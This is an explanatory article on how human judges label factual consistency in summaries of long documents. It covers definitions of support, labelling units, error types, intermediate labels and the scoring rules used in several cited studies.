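# Expert annotation of factual consistency in summaries of long documents

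## Long documents, their summaries and the need for human judges

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text, called the source, while keeping its main content. A summary is factually consistent if the source supports every statement in it. Many researchers call this property faithfulness, and some call it factuality. Language models now summarise reports, scientific papers, laws and whole novels, and some of their summaries contain unsupported statements, which the source either contradicts or gives no grounds for. To find these statements, researchers ask people, called judges or annotators, to label each part of a summary after comparing it with the source. Researchers use the labels to measure how often a model produces unsupported statements, and as the standard for testing programs that attempt the same check automatically.

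Current models still make such errors, though often subtle ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people rate summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models alongside human-written ones, without revealing which was which. The sources included Chinese web novels, scientific papers and European Union laws. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. Liu and colleagues describe distortions including altered quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. A judge has to go through a summary piece by piece to count its unsupported statements, because ratings of this kind don't provide that count.

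### What a judge does

Suppose that a county's auditors publish a 90-page report on its water supply. On page 12 they write that the county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes between 2019 and 2023. On page 71 they write: "Complaints about discoloured water fell by a third over the same period. We did not examine the cause." A language model produces this summary:

> Between 2019 and 2023 the county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes. Complaints about discoloured water fell by a third. The new pipes caused the improvement.

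A judge checking the summary one sentence at a time finds support for the first sentence on page 12 and for the second on page 71, and labels both as supported. Neither page supports the third. Before labelling it unsupported, the judge still has to look through the rest of the report, in case an appendix supports the claim that the new pipes improved the water. The sentence may be true, since new pipes could well have improved the water, but the judge decides only whether the report supports it.

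An annotator can confirm a statement from a single passage, but may have to search the entire source to reject it. For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. Nearly all the freelancers they questioned relied on keyword searches, especially for incorrect statements, where they had to search thoroughly to be confident that the source contained no support.

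In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of work to people who had already read one of 26 recent works of fiction. These readers checked claims, short statements that a language model had extracted from a summary and rewritten so that each made sense alone. They labelled each claim, explained the label and, where possible, quoted the book. One claim was that Patricia, a dead writer's mother, confronts June, the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The reader rejected it, writing "Patricia never confronts June", which no single quotation can prove.

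### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary expresses the content in new words. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) also describes a hybrid approach, more common for long sources, in which a program selects important passages and then rewrites them. A general-purpose language model asked for a summary normally writes an abstractive one.

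When a model rewrites a source, it may join a name from one paragraph to an event from another, or add a detail that it picked up in training. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) traced part of the problem to how developers trained the systems of that time. Training raised the probability of the words in human-written reference summaries but did not specifically reward systems for staying within the source. The references themselves often went beyond the source. In XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, the reference summary is each article's introductory sentence, where journalists put facts that don't appear in the rest of the article. For 500 of these articles, judges found unsupported content in 76.9% of the reference summaries and in 73% to 79% of the summaries from four systems. For example, one article reported that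 the Conservative Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, but in one system's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor.

Those systems are obsolete, and the figures describe single-sentence summaries of news. Models from 2024 did far better on whole books, but varied widely. Readers hired by Kim and colleagues labelled 91% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus as faithful, against 69% of those from Mixtral, an open-weight model.

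Copying text from the source removes most of this risk but not all of it, although the survey by Koh and colleagues describes extractive summaries as always consistent with the source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 extractive summaries of news articles and found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of them. One program placed a fragment about the more than 200 climbers who have died on Mount Everest directly before the fragment "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seemed to have died collecting litter. Most of the problems were milder, such as a pronoun with no clear referent, which affected 15.4% of the summaries. Only two kinds of error made a summary conflict with its source, wrong referents (3.9% of summaries) and false links between sentences (1.1%). If only these errors count as inconsistency, at most about one extractive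 summary in twenty was inconsistent.

### How long is long

Researchers define "long" by the length of either the summary or the source document. Krishna and colleagues call a dataset's summaries long-form if they average at least 150 words. In their survey, Koh and colleagues instead set a threshold of about 3,000 tokens for the source, where a token is a word or a piece of one. That threshold reflected the models of 2022, most of which could take in only 512 to 1,024 tokens at once. What counts as long changes with the technology. Researchers once treated CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, as a set of long documents, but it now counts as short.

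Across the eight long-form datasets that Krishna and colleagues list, the average source length ranges from 1,284 to 7,551 words. The books in *FABLES* are much longer, averaging 121,467 tokens, or roughly 90,000 English words, and the longest has 243,965 tokens.

| Dataset | Kind of source | Average source | Average summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news articles | 440 words | 24 words |
| CNN/DM | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 800 words | 60 words |
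| BillSum | US bills | 1,284 words | 174 words |
| PubMed | biomedical papers | 3,092 words | 205 words |
| SQuALITY | science-fiction stories | 5,194 words | 227 words |
| arXiv | scientific papers | 5,906 words | 163 words |
| GovReport | US government reports | 7,551 words | 547 words |
| *FABLES* | works of fiction | 121,467 tokens | 594 tokens |

A judge has more statements to label in a longer summary, and more places to look for each statement's support in a longer source. A judge can read an XSum article and its one-sentence summary in a few minutes. By contrast, the average *FABLES* summary is about 200 times shorter than its book, so a single sentence may condense several chapters.

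A judge of long documents also cannot rely on the opening pages. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) traced the sentences of 800 reference summaries back to the scientific papers and government reports they summarise. Someone who read only the first 1,000 tokens of a source would miss about 80% of the information in the reference summary, compared with about 40% after 4,000 tokens and about 20% after 8,000. News writers, by contrast, put the important facts first, and earlier research found 60% of the most important sentences in CNN/DM articles in the first third of the text.

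### Why word overlap cannot settle consistency

An automatic score avoids much of this labour. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the most widely used one in *ROUGE* (2004). A program counts the words, word pairs and longer sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries written by people. The count is repeatable, but it measures shared wording, and two texts can share nearly all their words while contradicting each other.

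Suppose the reference summary of the audit report is "Complaints about discoloured water fell by a third, but the auditors did not examine why." If a model writes "rose" instead of "fell", 14 of the reference's 15 words still match. The simplest form of ROUGE, the share of the reference's words that recur in the summary, is then 0.93. "Reports of off-colour water dropped by one third, for reasons the audit left open" keeps the meaning but shares only four words with the reference, so it scores 0.27. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) has a similar pair of answers about the Apollo 11 mission, in which the false answer also scores higher.

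Another weakness is that ROUGE, as researchers normally use it, compares the summary only with a reference, not with the source. A reference for a long report leaves out most of the report, so a well-supported statement adds nothing to the score if the reference omits that point. The reference may also be faulty. Koh and colleagues had people inspect 743 reference summaries from the arXiv dataset for their survey. More than 60% contained noise such as missing text, and in more than 15% the errors affected at least half of the summary.

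Measurements support these arguments. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE and the judges' faithfulness labels, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For long sources, Koh and colleagues gave some models the source sentences that maximise ROUGE and others the opening of the source. Three judges then labelled 408 summaries sentence by sentence. The models given the selected sentences generally wrote more relevant summaries, but often less consistent ones. ROUGE was still the best automatic measure of relevance in that study, which is closer to what Lin designed it for. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe overlap scores as poorly correlated with human judgement and prone to penalise valid paraphrases.

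Researchers have therefore built automatic metrics that score factual consistency itself, mostly by comparing the summary with its source. Some metrics generate questions from the summary and look for the answers in the source. Others are language models instructed to verify each statement. These metrics can also be wrong, and readers cannot tell this from the score alone. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) point out in *LongDocFACTScore* that the metrics of that time cut off, on average, more than half of a long source before scoring, and that their developers had tested them only on short documents. Models that accept more text avoid the cut-off, but they still need to be tested on long documents. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports less than ideal results for metrics based on language models, even on news articles.

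To test a metric, researchers run it on summaries that judges have already labelled and measure how closely its scores follow the labels. Flaws in the labels make the test less reliable. For example, if judges overlook a certain kind of error, a metric that also overlooks it will appear accurate.

### The choices that make up a protocol

Judges' labels depend on the protocol, which is the full set of rules for judging: what counts as support, what unit receives a label, which labels are available, which part of the source judges see, who the judges are, and how their labels are combined into a score. Researchers have no standard protocol for long summaries. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarisation and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the rest, 24 used rating scales for whole summaries, 13 had people compare two summaries, and only four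 collected a label for each sentence.

Three protocols for long sources show how far the choices can diverge:

| Choice | Krishna and colleagues | Bishop and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | stories and biomedical papers | biomedical and other scientific papers | works of fiction |
| Unit | clause-like piece of a sentence | sentence, three sampled per summary | extracted claim |
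| Labels | supported or not | supported or not | faithful, unfaithful, partial support, can't verify |
| Material shown | whole source, with highlighted hints | two short excerpts per sentence | whole book, which the judge had already read |
| Judges | freelancers with relevant professional experience | clinicians, final-year clinical students and science graduates | readers hired online |

Results can depend on how much of the document judges read and how much of the summary each label covers. Bishop and colleagues gave their judges two excerpts to spare them from reading whole papers, but those judges could not see support elsewhere in the paper. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that judges who give one label to a whole summary tend to accept it when most of its sentences are supported, even though the usual definition requires support for all of them.

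Most protocols have several judges label the same units so that researchers can measure agreement, which is how often the judges choose the same label, usually corrected for chance matches. Low agreement suggests that the rules are unclear or the cases are hard. Judges with high agreement apply the rules in the same way, but they may all miss the same error.

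## What counts as an unsupported statement

Annotators need a rule for deciding when a source supports a statement. Most rules count a sentence that repeats the source as supported and one that contradicts it as unsupported. They differ on conclusions a reader would draw that the source doesn't state, interpretations, and true background facts that come from outside the source.

### Definitions in use

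Krishna and colleagues took their definition of an error from SQuALITY, the collection of science-fiction stories. A statement is an error if it contradicts the source or is "not directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed by the source document". A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. "Heavily implied" is looser and lets a judge accept what any attentive reader would conclude.

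Krishna and colleagues gave this wording to the judges who rated whole biomedical summaries. The judges who checked the same summaries clause by clause had a simpler rule, which was to reject any clause that contradicted the source or whose information was "not present". A judge who took "not present" literally could reject a conclusion that a judge rating the whole summary accepted as heavily implied.

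Other researchers mention only entailment. For SummEval, a 2021 dataset of labelled news summaries, Fabbri and colleagues required every statement in a consistent summary to follow from the source. Bishop and colleagues did the same for LongSciVerify, a dataset of labelled summaries of scientific papers. How strict this requirement is depends on the judge, because language researchers often use "entails" for anything a reader would normally infer.

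In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had people check 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories average 767 words, so the study is useful here for its definition of consistency, not as evidence about long sources. Their instructions define a consistent summary as one that neither misrepresents details of the story nor includes details the story does not support. They told judges to ignore commentary, meaning sentences that interpret a story's themes instead of telling its plot.

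The story that Subbiah and colleagues used to screen applicants illustrates the differences. The narrator spends an evening with an old friend whose wife has died. After the friend leaves, the narrator wishes he had taken the whiskey bottle with him, because it will now "sit on my headstone" until the groundskeepers come. The last column of the table gives the official answers for three statements from a summary of this story. The other two columns follow from the wording of the definitions.

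| Statement in the summary | Stated, heavily implied or entailed | Entailed, read strictly | Subbiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator is dead | supported | unsupported | supported |
| The friend talked about his promotion | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| The story reflects the enduring bonds of friendship | arguably supported | unsupported | ignored as commentary |

The text does not strictly imply that the narrator is dead, since a living person can own a headstone, but any reader would conclude it. If a summary contained only the first and last of these statements, one judge could find it fully consistent and another could find it entirely unsupported.

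Judges who share a definition still have to decide how strong an implication must be. In another of the stories, a beam of light carries off a man who can still taste the coke he bought at a gas station. A model wrote that the light took him from his car. The gas station makes a car likely, but all three judges rejected the sentence because nothing in the story puts him in one.

### Contradictions and additions

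An unsupported statement either contradicts the source or adds something to it. Krishna and colleagues illustrated both for their raters with an encyclopedia-style text about vitamin C. In the text, two scientists receive Nobel Prizes in 1937 for work that included discovering the vitamin, so a summary that gives the year as 1955 contradicts the source. The text also lists foods that contain vitamin C, but apples are not on the list. A summary that mentions vitamin C in apples therefore adds a fact, and Krishna and colleagues told raters to mark it as incorrect even though it is true.

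Many protocols offer judges only "supported" and "unsupported", so the labels don't show how many rejected claims contradict the source and how many merely lack support. Kim and colleagues could separate the two because the readers who checked their book summaries also explained their labels. In 50.5% of the explanations they analysed for rejected claims, the reader contradicted the claim directly, and in another 30.1% indirectly. In the remaining 19.4%, the reader objected only that the book did not support the claim. Lack of support accounted for 40.8% of the explanations for GPT-4-Turbo, 23.1% for Mixtral and none for Claude 3 Opus, though the analysis included only 12 rejected claims from Claude 3 Opus.

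Some statements both add information and contradict the source. In the county water audit example, the sentence "The new pipes caused the improvement" adds a cause. If readers take it as a finding of the audit, it also contradicts the auditors' statement that they did not examine the cause.

### True statements that are missing from the source

Liu and colleagues object to marking true but unsupported statements as errors in summaries that explain technical work to the public. In SciNews, one of their datasets, each source is a research paper and the human-written summary is a news article about it. Journalists explain terms and add background that the researchers took for granted. Liu and colleagues argue that people usually add such material to help the reader, while models more often make it up. Checking against the source alone would then penalise human writers more than models.

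The evidence comes from four automatic metrics, not human judges. Each metric splits a summary into claims and looks for evidence for each one. When the research paper was the only source of evidence, the human summaries in SciNews scored 0.689 on average, lower than the summaries from all five models, which averaged 0.741. On the other four datasets, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' summaries. When web pages were added as evidence, the human score for SciNews rose to about the level of the other datasets.

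This suggests that much of what the journalists added was accurate. But the human summaries in SciNews are published news articles, so a web search could return the article being checked, or another outlet's version of it, as evidence for its own claims. The dispute matters less for other kinds of summary. The SciNews prompt invited models to explain technical terms, whereas the prompts for the other four datasets forbade outside information. On those four, human summaries did better with or without web evidence.

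Whether to count a true statement that isn't in the source as unsupported depends on what the summary is for. A lawyer reading a summary of a court file needs to know what is in the file, and a true addition could lead her to cite something that isn't there. Someone new to physics may need such an addition to understand a paper. Researchers who care about both uses can ask annotators for two labels, one for support in the source and one for truth, although checking truth means consulting other works.

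Annotators don't always separate whether a statement is true from whether the source supports it. One annotator working for Kim and colleagues rejected the claim that the novel *Wildfire* is the first in the Icebreaker series, explaining that it is the second but that the book does not mention this. If the summary had correctly called it the second, the book still would not have supported the statement, but an annotator who knew the series might well have accepted it.

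### Seven types of error

Labels can also record what is wrong with a sentence. Koh and colleagues had three judges check summaries of scientific papers and government reports and classify the errors into seven types, which Pagnoni and colleagues had devised in 2021 for news summaries. The examples below are invented and refer to the audit report, in which the county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes between 2019 and 2023.

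| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | the action or relation | The county repaired 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes. |
| Entity | who or what is involved, or its attributes | The auditors replaced 41 of the county's lead supply pipes. |
| Circumstance | details such as time or place | The county replaced 41 lead supply pipes between 2009 and 2013. |
| Coreference | what a pronoun or similar word refers to | The auditors studied the water supply. They replaced 41 lead pipes. |
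| Link | how statements are connected | Complaints fell by a third because the county replaced 41 pipes. |
| Out of article | the content is not in the source | The new pipes cost the county $9 million. |
| Grammar | the sentence is unreadable | The county of lead 41 replaced pipes a third complaints. |

The types overlap. The entity and coreference examples both falsely state that the auditors replaced the pipes, and differ only in wording. The link example is also an addition, since the auditors gave no cause. A grammar error fits the list poorly, because a sentence that nobody can understand makes no statement for the source to support.

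This scheme helps identify which part of a sentence a model tends to get wrong, but it doesn't record how much of the source a judge must consider to notice the error. A false link may join facts from two neighbouring sentences or, as in the example, from pages 12 and 71.

### Conclusions that depend on a whole book

Kim and colleagues therefore classified errors differently, by the subject of the claim and by the reasoning the reader used to reject it. The researchers analysed 205 of the 247 claims that readers had marked as unfaithful, setting aside 42 that needed further clarification from the readers. The percentages add up to about 100% even though a claim could receive several labels, so they are shares of labels, not of claims.

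| Subject of the claim | Share | Reasoning used to reject it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character, relationship or place | 38.6% | Indirect, from several facts or from lack of support | 50.2% |
| Event | 31.5% | Direct, from one fact | 36.8% |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | Subjective judgement | 7.2% |
| Theme, setting or narrative style | 11.2% | Information from outside the book | 5.7% |
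| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | | |

Two claims about the same novel show the difference between direct and indirect reasoning. The first was that a gathering took place at Victor's house, which the reader rejected because the book sets it at Helen's. The second was that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. No sentence in the book directly contradicts this, but the reader pointed out that Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home, while Alex, whose background the author barely describes, clearly does not live that way.

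The 50.2% figure overstates how often readers had to combine facts, because the category also includes claims they rejected for lack of support. For example, one reader found no evidence that Maggie, a former intelligence officer, was also a skilled assassin. Events were not reliably easier to check than other subjects, since their labels involved direct evidence and inference equally often (46.5% each).

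If judges may use inference to reject a claim, they should also be able to use it to accept one. Under strict entailment, a summary could hardly say that two characters in a novel distrust each other unless the novelist had written nearly those words. Subbiah and colleagues describe a case in which the judges read a story too literally. The narrator, Hope, explains that Margaret Scott cursed her father "with me as the vessel", and a summary called Hope a victim of the curse. GPT-4, which was proposing possible errors to the judges, flagged this as an error on the grounds that the father was the target, and the judges agreed. The researchers overruled them because Hope also suffers under the curse and describes herself as cursed.

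### Narrators and characters who are mistaken

In fiction, a statement can match the text almost word for word and still be wrong. In one story used by Subbiah and colleagues, a small terrier hears "I'll see you tomorrow", spoken with such emotion that he takes the last word for his name. The author then writes that the dog knew "that his name was Tomorrow". A model's summary described him as "a small terrier named Tomorrow". A judge looking for a direct statement in the story could accept this description, but the researchers count it as an error because readers can tell that the dog has misunderstood.

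A model made the opposite mistake in a summary where the main character, a dog, "learns" that a girl has gone to hospital. Readers can work out where the girl is, but nothing in the story lets the dog know.

Another of their stories depends on a double meaning. The narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and keeps repeating that her heart is his. He serves the meal on a single plate, stabs her, cuts out her heart and eats it. One model wrote that he "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day", and another that he prepares a meal for her. Subbiah and colleagues count both as errors, because he invited her in order to kill her and the meal was for himself. A judge can see this only after reading to the end and reconsidering the beginning. Judges who labelled the summary sentence by sentence missed the error about love. Whether the claim about love is an error is open to dispute, though, because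 in the last lines the narrator looks forward to finding "a new love".

A third story begins with a narrator at a graveside remembering a sweet, witty mother. The mother's voice then calls the narrator a brat, and the narrator replies that at least the mother can't hurt anyone now. Three models' summaries described the conversation as fond or comforting, and a judge could defend all three by quoting the opening lines.

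Judges could handle such cases by asking who holds the belief. A summary that mentions "a terrier who thinks his name is Tomorrow" would be supported under every definition above. The same test is useful for court files, where one witness may testify that a traffic light was green and another that it was red. The file supports the statement that the first witness reported a green light, but not that the light was green.

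### Themes and statements of absence

A reader may be sure whether a claim about a book's themes is true and still have no passage to quote as evidence. One reader told Kim and colleagues that it was easy to tell whether a claim such as "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but hard to find the passage that best proved it. Another said that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

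Subbiah and colleagues tell judges to ignore commentary, which avoids arguments over interpretation but also excludes some plain errors. A reader of one novel complained to Kim and colleagues that the claims dwelt on the digital age, although the story is not set in the modern world. The model seems to have built a theme out of the author's social media accounts, which appear at the end of the book. A judge who ignored commentary would not count this error. Judges could instead label interpretations separately, so that researchers can report results with and without them.

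Confirming that a document supports a statement is usually easier than ruling support out, but the reverse can be true when the statement is that something is absent. If a summary of the audit report contains the sentence "The report does not mention cost", a single mention of cost disproves it, and only a complete search can confirm it. Some negative statements, though, are supported directly by the text. In an example from Krishna and colleagues, a summary contains the correct statement that Retief is not Lemuel's cousin, which Lemuel himself says in the story.

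Judges also have to distinguish statements about what the document leaves out from statements about the world. If the audit report contains nothing about schools, it supports "The report does not discuss schools" but not "The county found no lead pipes in its schools". Neither Krishna and colleagues nor Subbiah and colleagues included a specific rule for such statements in their instructions to judges.

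### "Partial support" and "can't verify"

Some researchers let judges express doubt. Kim and colleagues had readers label a claim "faithful" if it accurately reflected the narrative, or "unfaithful" if it misrepresented it. Readers could also choose "partial support" if the narrative partly corroborated the claim, or "can't verify" if they could not tell either way.

| Model that wrote the summaries | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partial support | Can't verify |
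|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.6% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 2.7% |

Readers labelled 417 of the 3,158 claims "partial support", far more than they labelled "unfaithful". The error rate across all models is about 8% if only unfaithful claims count as errors, and 21% if partly supported claims count too. Counting partly supported claims also affects comparisons between models. GPT-4 has a lower rate of unfaithful claims than GPT-4-Turbo, but a slightly higher combined rate (20.5% against 19.7%).

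Many of these labels probably reflect an unclear rule more than any vagueness in the books. Some claims contained several statements, so a reader could find one part true and another false. Under the usual definition, such a claim is unsupported, and splitting it would show which part is false.

The boundary between "partial support" and "unfaithful" was also unclear. One claim was that Lilly's abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders were so meticulous. The reader labelled the whole claim unfaithful but disputed only the reason, since the ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because he abused Lilly. Another reader could have justified "partial support" equally well.

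"Can't verify" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the book doesn't address the claim, that the book can be interpreted in two ways, or that the reader doesn't remember. Under the definitions used elsewhere, a statement that the source doesn't address is unsupported, and a reader treated the claim about Maggie the assassin that way. Readers could cite no evidence for or against 107 claims, but they chose "can't verify" for only 71.

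Some cases would remain unclear under any rule. One claim described a character called Forest as torn between protecting his sister and confronting his past. The reader rejected it, writing "I don't think Forest makes any real effort" to confront that past. Another careful reader of the same chapters might disagree. The reader labelled the claim "unfaithful", so it was not recorded as a doubtful case. With more precise options, judges could mark which part of a claim lacks support and, when they can't decide, record whether the source doesn't address it or can be read in two ways.

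When Kim and colleagues tested automatic metrics, they left out both intermediate labels because they considered them more subjective. The two labels cover about 15% of the claims in the dataset, including many that human readers would also find hardest to judge.

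## Judging whole summaries, sentences or single claims

Researchers have to decide how finely to divide a summary before labelling starts, because the more statements a judge assesses at once, the more often the judge finds that the source supports only some of them. Some researchers ask for a single label or rating for the whole summary. Others divide it into sentences, clauses or claims, collect a label for each, and calculate a score for the summary from those labels.

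### How finely to divide a summary

Rating a whole summary saves the work of dividing it but doesn't locate the errors. Sentences are the easiest units to produce because a program can find most of the boundaries. Koh and colleagues collected labels for 4,190 of them. But a summary sentence often combines several facts. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) discusses an example from a short news article. A model wrote that Lufthansa had launched a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike that could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. A judge who labels the whole sentence "unsupported" doesn't record that half of it is correct.

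The facts in one summary sentence may also come from widely separated passages of a long document. Using a program that matches words, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini estimated that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine material from more than one source sentence. The source sentences were spread over 15 sentences or more in 64% of these cases for government reports and 71% for chemistry papers. A judge who finds support for one part of such a summary sentence still has to look elsewhere for the rest.

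Krishna and colleagues found that the sentences in their summaries were overloaded in this way, so they split them at conjunctions and punctuation marks into smaller pieces, often clauses. They decided against splitting further, into single names and numbers for example, because labelling so many units would cost too much.

The table below divides an invented sentence about the county water audit in three ways. As before, only the cause lacks support.

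| Unit | Text that the judge labels | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes, and this cut complaints about discoloured water by a third. | unsupported |
| Clause | The county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes | supported |
| Clause | and this cut complaints about discoloured water by a third | unsupported |
| Claim | The county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes. | supported |
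| Claim | Complaints about discoloured water fell by a third. | supported |
| Claim | Replacing the pipes caused the fall in complaints. | unsupported |

For the same summary, the share of supported units is zero when counted by sentence, one half by clause and two thirds by claim.

A clause can be hard to understand alone, such as when it contains a "this" that refers to an earlier clause. Krishna and colleagues therefore highlighted each clause inside the full summary, so that the judge could read the text around it. Highlighting helps less when the error is in the connection between two clauses. For example, a summary of an audit report might say "Complaints fell by a third because the county replaced 41 pipes." If the report supports both statements and only the word "because" is wrong, a judge who checks them separately could accept both and miss the error.

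Judges can also mark errors directly, without dividing the summary beforehand. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, had chemists highlight every error in 75 abstracts that three systems had written for 25 chemistry papers. The chemists found an average of 1.90 errors per abstract for the best system and 3.24 for the worst. Highlights show exactly where the errors are. But an error count doesn't include correct statements, so a system that writes longer abstracts has more chances to score badly.

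### Claims that a language model rewrites

Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the claims for their readers. They told it to replace pronouns with names and, where possible, to include the relevant time, place and cause, so that each claim made sense alone. They then compared a random sample of 100 claims with the summaries and found that every claim accurately reflected its summary. The true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or about 90 of the 3,158 claims in the dataset.

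Kim and colleagues also looked for statements that GPT-4 left out when it extracted claims. It extracted 450 claims from 20 summaries containing 371 sentences and omitted 3.8% of the sentences (about 14). Most of these were generic, such as a remark that the narrative unfolds with intrigue and danger. GPT-4 also dropped parts of sentences. In one summary, a healer stands trial for witchcraft because of abilities that her village misunderstands, but GPT-4 left the misunderstanding out of the claims. Kim and colleagues considered these omissions minor, but readers never label the omitted statements, so any errors in them go unrecorded.

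The published claims for one novel, *Divine Rivals*, contain a few problems that did not appear in the sample of 100. According to one summary, the heroine, Iris, writes letters to her brother on a magical typewriter, and her rival Roman secretly receives them. In the list of claims, she uses the typewriter "to send letters to Roman Kitt". A reader might reject this claim because Iris meant the letters for her brother, although the summary was correct on that point. Another claim begins "Their relationship evolves" without naming the couple, contrary to the instructions. The readers had the list of claims and the text of the book but not the summary, so they could not tell whether a mistake came from the summarising model or from the extraction.

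Researchers who split summaries into "atomic" claims also disagree about how small a claim should be. The prompt that Kim and colleagues used produced about 1.2 claims per sentence in the 20 summaries they checked. Zhang, Feng and Zhou, using a different model and a prompt designed for checking biographies, got 4.7 claims per sentence on one dataset and 5.0 on another. At those rates, a 20-sentence summary would yield about 24 claims with the first prompt and about 100 with the second.

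### Whole-summary ratings compared with clause labels

Krishna and colleagues tested whether dividing summaries makes the scores more consistent. They compared two kinds of judgement on the same 120 summaries of science-fiction stories (SQuALITY) and biomedical papers (PubMed), some by people and the rest by four models. Three judges rated each summary as a whole. In a separate task, three judges labelled every clause as supported or not, and the researchers averaged each judge's labels:

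F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of clauses, and each f is 1 if the judge accepted that clause and 0 otherwise. A judge who accepts 18 of 20 clauses gives the summary a score of 0.9, or 90 on a 100-point scale. A system's score is the average over all its summaries.

The researchers then measured how much the three judges disagreed on each summary by taking the standard deviation of their scores. The table gives the average in points out of 100. For the last row, they prevented the models from copying any run of six words from the source, because the PubMed systems otherwise copied heavily.

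| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, though the ratings were less certain about which was best. On SQuALITY, human summaries came first, followed by the models BART-DPR and BART. On PubMed with restricted copying, human summaries again came first, ahead of LongT5 and BigBird.

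Krishna and colleagues recommend fine-grained labels based on these results, but they changed more than the unit being judged. For whole summaries of the stories, they reused ratings from 1 to 100 by professional writers and editors who had helped to create SQuALITY. For the papers, they hired three new raters, two with doctorates in biomedical fields, to give ratings from 0 to 5. They chose new people so that earlier work on the clauses could not influence the ratings. The clause judges also saw highlighted source passages as hints and followed a differently worded rule about what to reject. Any of these differences could have affected the spread.

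The rating scale accounts for part of the spread on PubMed. Each step on the scale of 0 to 5 is worth 20 points out of 100, so if two judges give a summary 4 and the third gives it 5, the standard deviation is between 9 and 12 points, depending on the formula. The average of 11.8 is therefore about what would result if one judge differed from the other two by a single step.

Averaging also reduces spread by itself, so judges can give similar scores while disagreeing about which clauses are wrong. Suppose that three judges each mislabel 10% of clauses, at random and independently. The standard deviation of a judge's label for a single clause is 30 points, but for a score averaged over 20 clauses it falls to 30/√20, or 6.7 points. Yet all three judges would agree on only 73% of the clauses. The PubMed results were close to this, with the three judges unanimous on 74% of the clauses and a spread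 of 7.3 in their scores.

The improvement is still useful, since a researcher who needs a stable score benefits from the cancelling. Krishna and colleagues also report a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale. They calculated how closely automatic metrics correlated with the human scores on PubMed, and how much this correlation varied when they resampled the judges. The range of uncertainty averaged 0.35 with whole-summary ratings and 0.15 with clause labels. The clause labels gave more repeatable results in this experiment, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the smaller unit. To find out, researchers could randomly assign judges from one pool to the two tasks, with the same definition of an error and the same view of the source.

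### Turning unit labels into a score

Averaging the labels gives the share of supported units, which over many summaries is the chance that a randomly chosen unit is supported. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) relies on this interpretation when it has crowd workers label only one sentence from each summary. The alternative all-or-nothing rule counts a summary as consistent only if every unit is supported.

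The two rules differ most on long summaries. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a typical XSum summary of about 24 words contains two or three of their clause-like units. At that rate, a 227-word SQuALITY summary contains 19 to 28. If a judge rejects one unit out of 20, the summary scores 0.95 by the share of units accepted but 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, which would give the same score to a summary with 20 errors.

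Length alone can therefore make a model look worse under the all-or-nothing rule. Take a model that gets each unit right 97% of the time, and suppose that its errors are independent. The chance that a summary contains no errors is 0.97 multiplied by itself once for each unit:

| Units in the summary | Calculation | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97³ | 91% |
| 20 | 0.97²⁰ | 54% |

The same arithmetic applies to judges' mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects 3% of supported units would fail 46% of perfect 20-unit summaries.

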